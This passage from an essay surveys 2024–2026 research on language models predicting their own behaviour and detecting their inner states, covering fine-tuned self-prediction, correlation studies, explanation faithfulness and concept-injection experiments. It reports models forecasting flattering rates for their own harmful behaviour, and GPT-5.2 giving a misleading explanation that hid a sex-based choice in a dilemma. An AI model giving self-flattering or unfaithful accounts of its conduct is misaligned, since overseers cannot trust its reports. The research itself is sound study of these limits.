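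The models also became better at predicting the probabilities of their answers, although their training examples gave only the most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict that the second letter will be "a" with a probability of 70%. On one such task, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23 points to 8.7. A different model trained to predict Llama still had a gap of 21.3 points.

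Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. None of these examples asked for a self-prediction. In the researchers' illustration, the model used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continued it with "China". If its self-knowledge were only a stored description of its old behaviour, it should still predict that the second letter of its answer would be "o", not "h". On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

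This is the most direct evidence against the idea that self-prediction keeps an agent from changing. The model changed, and its forecasts partly adjusted without further training in self-prediction. However, the change came from outside the model, and its forecasts were far from perfect, at 35% accuracy.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. To find the second letter of its answer, it may start to compute the answer internally and then read off the letter. This would explain why the forecasts changed along with the behaviour, and why the models couldn't beat the simple guess when the answer was long, such as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. Working out the character may require much of the work of writing the story. An agent whose behaviour is irreducible faces the same difficulty, although nobody has proved that story-writing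 is irreducible.

In another test, Llama predicted its own behavior no better than another model did. The test was to predict whether Llama would abandon an answer when someone asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, was right 76.5% of the time.

### The dispute over privileged access

As of October 2026, researchers still disagreed about how far Binder's result extends. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview published that month, calls the evidence mixed.

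The largest set of negative results comes from Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on nine sets of situations. In one set, each situation was a school subject, and the researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when someone disagreed. They asked each model to forecast its own rates, then calculated the correlation between the forecast and measured rates across situations. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

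| What the forecaster saw | Model forecasting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, when the same model forecast AI agents in general |
| The model's results in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, when a different model read the same results |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, when the same model forecast AI agents in general |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35, for the average of other models' forecasts about themselves |

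The last comparison is a little unfair, because averaging several forecasts cancels out some of their errors. The other comparisons are harder to dismiss. If a model had special knowledge of itself, removing "you" from the question should have made its forecasts worse, and it didn't. The models' answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own, with a correlation of 0.25 for other models and 0.27 for themselves. The word "you" mainly made the forecasts more flattering. When a high rate of some behaviour was harmful, models given only a description put their own rate about 15 points below that of AI agents in general.

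This was not because all the models behaved alike. On some tests they nearly did, so there was little distinctive about any one model to predict. But in tests where the models acted over several steps, most of the measurable variation was specific to the model. The researchers detected no advantage for larger models, although the data don't rule out a small one.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of what they had been trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the forecasts partly described the models as they were before training. Peter had the same problem when he read his brain's forecast on a monitor. Measuring the new behaviour and training the model again would work if the changes became smaller each time, as with the woman deciding whether to go to a party. The researchers call this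 a "fixed-point problem".

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of models' behavior. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They used thousands of such findings to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behavior, and the training improved these predictions considerably. But when they trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This might not hold for larger models.

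Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report evidence on the other side. They asked 18 models to make 7,000 judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different case, with and without reading the explanation. Reading the explanations removed between 11% and 36.5% of the second model's errors. For comparison, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85% would remove 25%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

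Some explanations were seriously misleading, however. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although the numbers were still equal. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

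An explanation can help us predict someone even if it doesn't come from looking inward. A doctor who says she worries most about chest pain may just be telling us what she believes about heart disease. She will use the same beliefs for the next patient, so her explanation helps us predict her whether or not she observed herself reaching the diagnosis.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) repeated Binder's comparison without fine-tuning and with more tasks. In one task, the model predicted a particular word of its own reply, up to the tenth. In another, it saw one of its own replies and chose which of five differently worded questions had produced it. Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, a result this strong would occur about 2% of the time.

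They also asked GPT-5.2 to forecast, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning. Its forecasts were closer to its considered choices than its immediate answers were. The model may have foreseen a change of mind before working through the argument for it, or the request for a forecast may have made it attend to more of the dilemma and answer more carefully. The researchers conjectured the second explanation for a different model, Qwen3-32B. If it also holds for GPT-5.2, the model had begun to deliberate when it made its forecast, much like the agent that forecasts Friday's choice by weighing Friday's reasons.

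An earlier study suggests why privileged access is easy to overestimate. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and others (2025) compared 21 models' statements about strings of words with the probabilities the models assigned to those strings. The researchers attributed any agreement to general similarity between models. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so its statements about language may match its own behaviour without introspection.

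The results conflict less if we separate predictions of short answers from predictions of general tendencies. A model can perhaps compute the second letter of its next answer in the course of producing that answer. It can't work out in the same way how often it gives up correct answers across many conversations, because it has to have those conversations, or know a record of them, to find the rate. Blandfort and Pawar give roughly this explanation for why their results differ from Binder's. It fits most of the evidence, though the "Are you sure?" result shows that a model may have no advantage over an outsider in predicting even a fairly short exchange.

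### Detecting and controlling inner states

Other experiments test whether models can report their current internal states. This ability differs from self-prediction, but an agent whose self-model can't represent its current state has a poor basis for predicting its next one.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model. He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, sometimes before they had written anything they could have inferred it from. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed.

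Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with two large open models and 821 concepts. One of the models, Qwen, reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, depending on where in the network they added the pattern. It named the right concept in at most 13.9%, and three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". It never reported an injection in 30 trials without one, so it seems to have detected that something was unusual without being able to identify it.

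Even that may be too strong a claim. With one of the settings, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that pushed a model towards a concept only through the wording of the conversation. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even after the researchers had explained the difference. In other tests, models had to predict labels calculated from their own inner activity, and a simple program given only the input text did about as well.

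Models may also be unable to change their inner states at will. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, told four models to repeat the same sentence 50 times and maximize a score, without explaining that the score depended on the model's inner activity, such as how positive it was. Because the words stayed the same, a model could raise the score only by changing that activity. Some of the effects were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and tasks. In the tests of positive feeling, the measured positivity tended to rise over the session whether the score rewarded it, punished it or was random.
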